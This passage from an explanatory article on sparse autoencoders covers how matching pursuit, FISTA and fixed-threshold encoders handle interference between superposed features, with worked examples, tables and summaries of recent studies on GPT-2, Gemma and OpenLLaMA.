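The researchers also trained three kinds of encoder on layer 9 of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 500 latents per method, and a second copy used it to predict which examples would activate the latent. The median F1 of these predictions was 0.83 for the MLP and about 0.6 for both the one-step encoder and a form of sparse coding. The explanations came from each latent's strongest activations, so the test is weak evidence about readings near the threshold. The researchers suspect that poor training limited the sparse coding method's performance, and they did not test JumpReLU.

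### When subtraction fits the interference

Matching pursuit accounts for other features by subtracting their contributions. It selects the latent whose direction has the largest projection onto the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. In the three-feature example, it gets every input in the table right. When B is active at 1, it selects B first, and subtracting B's contribution leaves nothing for A.

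But subtraction can reconstruct an input perfectly from the wrong features. If B and C are both active at 0.5, their sum is (0.8, 0), the same vector as A at 0.8. Matching pursuit chooses A and leaves no remainder, so it falsely detects A and misses both B and C.

Something similar seems to happen at scale. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced SynthSAEBench's dimensions and kept L0 at 25, matching pursuit reconstructed more of the data's variance, but its F1 and the alignment of its directions got worse. They conclude that matching pursuit overfits the interference.

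Random directions can reconstruct a vector more easily in few dimensions than in many. By a rough calculation, the best of 4,096 random directions typically accounts for about 5% of a random vector's squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. Choosing the best direction and subtracting its contribution 25 times would remove more than half of the squared length in 256 dimensions, but only about an eighth in 1,536. If almost any set of directions reconstructs well, the reconstruction error probably does little to steer training towards the right ones.

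The result is a warning about matching pursuit, not about flexible encoders in general. This version of matching pursuit always makes a fixed number of choices, even when the remainder is already small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left out early stopping because it complicates training and had not improved results before. The autoencoder that Claude Opus 4.6 helped design for the same benchmark also had a more elaborate encoder, and it reached an F1 of 0.97.

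### Known directions and learned directions

Finding which features are active when their directions are known is a different problem from learning the directions (the "dictionary"). Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the two problems using synthetic data. Their main tool was an algorithm called FISTA, which starts with every strength at zero. In each round, it compares the reconstruction with the activation vector, adjusts the strengths and sets small ones to zero, so it corrects for the features found so far.

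With the true feature directions, FISTA's estimates of feature strength had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true strengths, for 50 to 10,000 features. But replacing only a sparse autoencoder's encoder with FISTA, while keeping the directions it had learned, did not meaningfully improve recovery because those directions were too inaccurate.

FISTA could also learn the directions at small scale. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, the correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once there were 1,000 training examples. With 10,000 features, it fell to about 0.3.

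This helps explain why the earlier results differ. Per-input optimisation clearly helped O'Neill and colleagues when they supplied the true directions, but matching pursuit on SynthSAEBench had to learn its directions. At current scales, wrong directions seem to cause more errors than fixed thresholds do.

The evidence from language models is limited. On eight text-classification tasks at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, classifiers were 95.8% accurate with latents learned with FISTA, 94.6% with latents from a TopK autoencoder, and 95.6% with the raw activations. The classifiers could combine all the latents, so these scores don't show how well any single latent detects its feature.

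The synthetic tests also showed a weakness that such tasks cannot reveal. Autoencoders did worse on combinations of features that the researchers had left out of the training data. A fixed encoder can come to rely on which features usually occur together. FISTA with known directions solves for each input separately, so unfamiliar combinations affected it little.

### When interference is not random

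Most of the calculations so far assume that interference follows the same bell curve, centered on zero, whether or not the feature is present. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that interference behaves like unstructured noise only when features are sparse and weakly correlated. If correlated features have suitable directions, their interference can reinforce the signal.

For example, let A be the earlier feature with strength 1 that is present on one input in a thousand, with interference of σ = 0.25. Add a neighbour B with strength 1 and an overlap of 0.3 with A, and suppose B is active on 60% of the inputs that contain A and on 5% of the others. B then adds 0.18 to A's reading on average when A is present and 0.015 when it is absent. Guo and colleagues point out that the bias can cancel a constant average shift, but no single constant cancels both of these shifts.

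The table shows the errors over a million inputs.

| Threshold for A | Misses | False positives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 on every input | 198 | 388 | 586 |
| 1.04 on every input | 315 | 92 | 407 |
| 1.08 if B is active, 0.99 if not | 302 | 86 | 388 |

Without B, the best threshold was 0.93, with 489 errors. With B's interference, the total can be lower, but only if the threshold rises to about 1.04. If it stays at 0.93, the 5% of inputs where B is active without A produce three quarters of the false positives. With an overlap of −0.3, the same correlation increases errors to about 740, even at the best fixed threshold.

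A threshold that depends on B makes only 19 fewer errors than the best fixed threshold, because B is just one source of interference and the rest still looks random. To do much better, an encoder would have to account for most of the active neighbours.

Correlations in the data can also shape the overlaps between features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the overlaps between class directions in models trained from different random starts. The correlation between two models' overlaps was about 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.80 to 0.92 when they were all correlated with one another. In the second case, the data largely determines which features interfere.

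*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes a measure called "effective interference" that accounts for both overlap and joint activity. It is zero for two features, A and B, that are never active together, however much they overlap. Such features never distort each other's strength, but B can still push A's reading above the threshold when A is absent, and the measure does not capture these false positives.

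### Uneven tails and related meanings

A bell curve approximates interference well when it is the sum of many small contributions, but a single close neighbour can make the approximation badly wrong. Suppose most of a latent's interference has a standard deviation of 0.1, and one neighbour with an overlap of 0.3 is active at strength 1 on 1% of inputs. If the total interference followed a bell curve, a threshold at 3.26 times its overall standard deviation would give false positives on 0.056% of the inputs where the feature is absent. The actual rate is about 0.38%, almost seven times as high.

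Training can also make the tail lighter, as it did in the toy models of Guo and colleagues, but this effect disappeared as the ratio of features to dimensions grew. Language models may therefore benefit little from it.

When one feature is a specific case of another, the effect of interference depends on its direction. If "golden retriever" and "dog" overlap positively, a golden retriever raises the reading for "dog", which is correct because a dog is present. But every poodle also activates "dog", which raises the reading for "golden retriever" even though no golden retriever is present. These false positives cluster on related inputs, so the latent can appear to represent a broader concept than it does.

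*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes this kind of overlap, which reflects structure in the data, from overlap between unrelated features that share space only because they rarely occur together. SynthSAEBench cannot test how much this distinction matters. A hierarchy governs which of its features fire together, but their directions start out random, so related features overlap no more than unrelated ones.

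### Does overlap carry information?

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) proposes that overlap between features encodes how they combine. For example, "surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis", and a network may store that relationship in the same space as the features. If so, a threshold that removed all interference would also remove some of this information.

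To test the idea, Claflin trained a TopK autoencoder with 50,000 latents on layer 16 of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. One extra component used a weighted sum of the latents' outputs to improve the reconstruction, and another used products of pairs of outputs. Training the autoencoder and the extra components together lowered the reconstruction error by about 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162. It also roughly halved a measure of how much the reconstructions disturb the language model's predictions.

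Before training everything together, Claflin added the extra components to a finished autoencoder and searched that version for units that respond to combinations. Changing one such unit affected the model's preference for formal and emotional words in a way that the separate effects of formality and emotion did not explain (F = 5.06, p = 0.027).

But most of the improvement does not need information about combinations. In the earlier version, the weighted sum supplied 95.5% of the correction. Adding a weighted sum of latent outputs to a linear decoder gives another linear decoder, if both use the same outputs. In the joint version, the weighted sum alone reduced the disturbance to predictions by 50.9%, and adding the products raised this only to 51.9%. Claflin acknowledges that a much larger autoencoder might learn some of these combinations as ordinary features.

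The test of formality and emotion is also weak evidence, because Claflin chose the unit from 7,500 for its strong response to the test sentences. The study covers one layer of one model and does not directly test whether overlap causes the effect. The decoder directions overlapped about as much in the joint version as in the ordinary autoencoder. It is also unclear what the new units represent, since they activated most strongly on words such as "that" and on punctuation.
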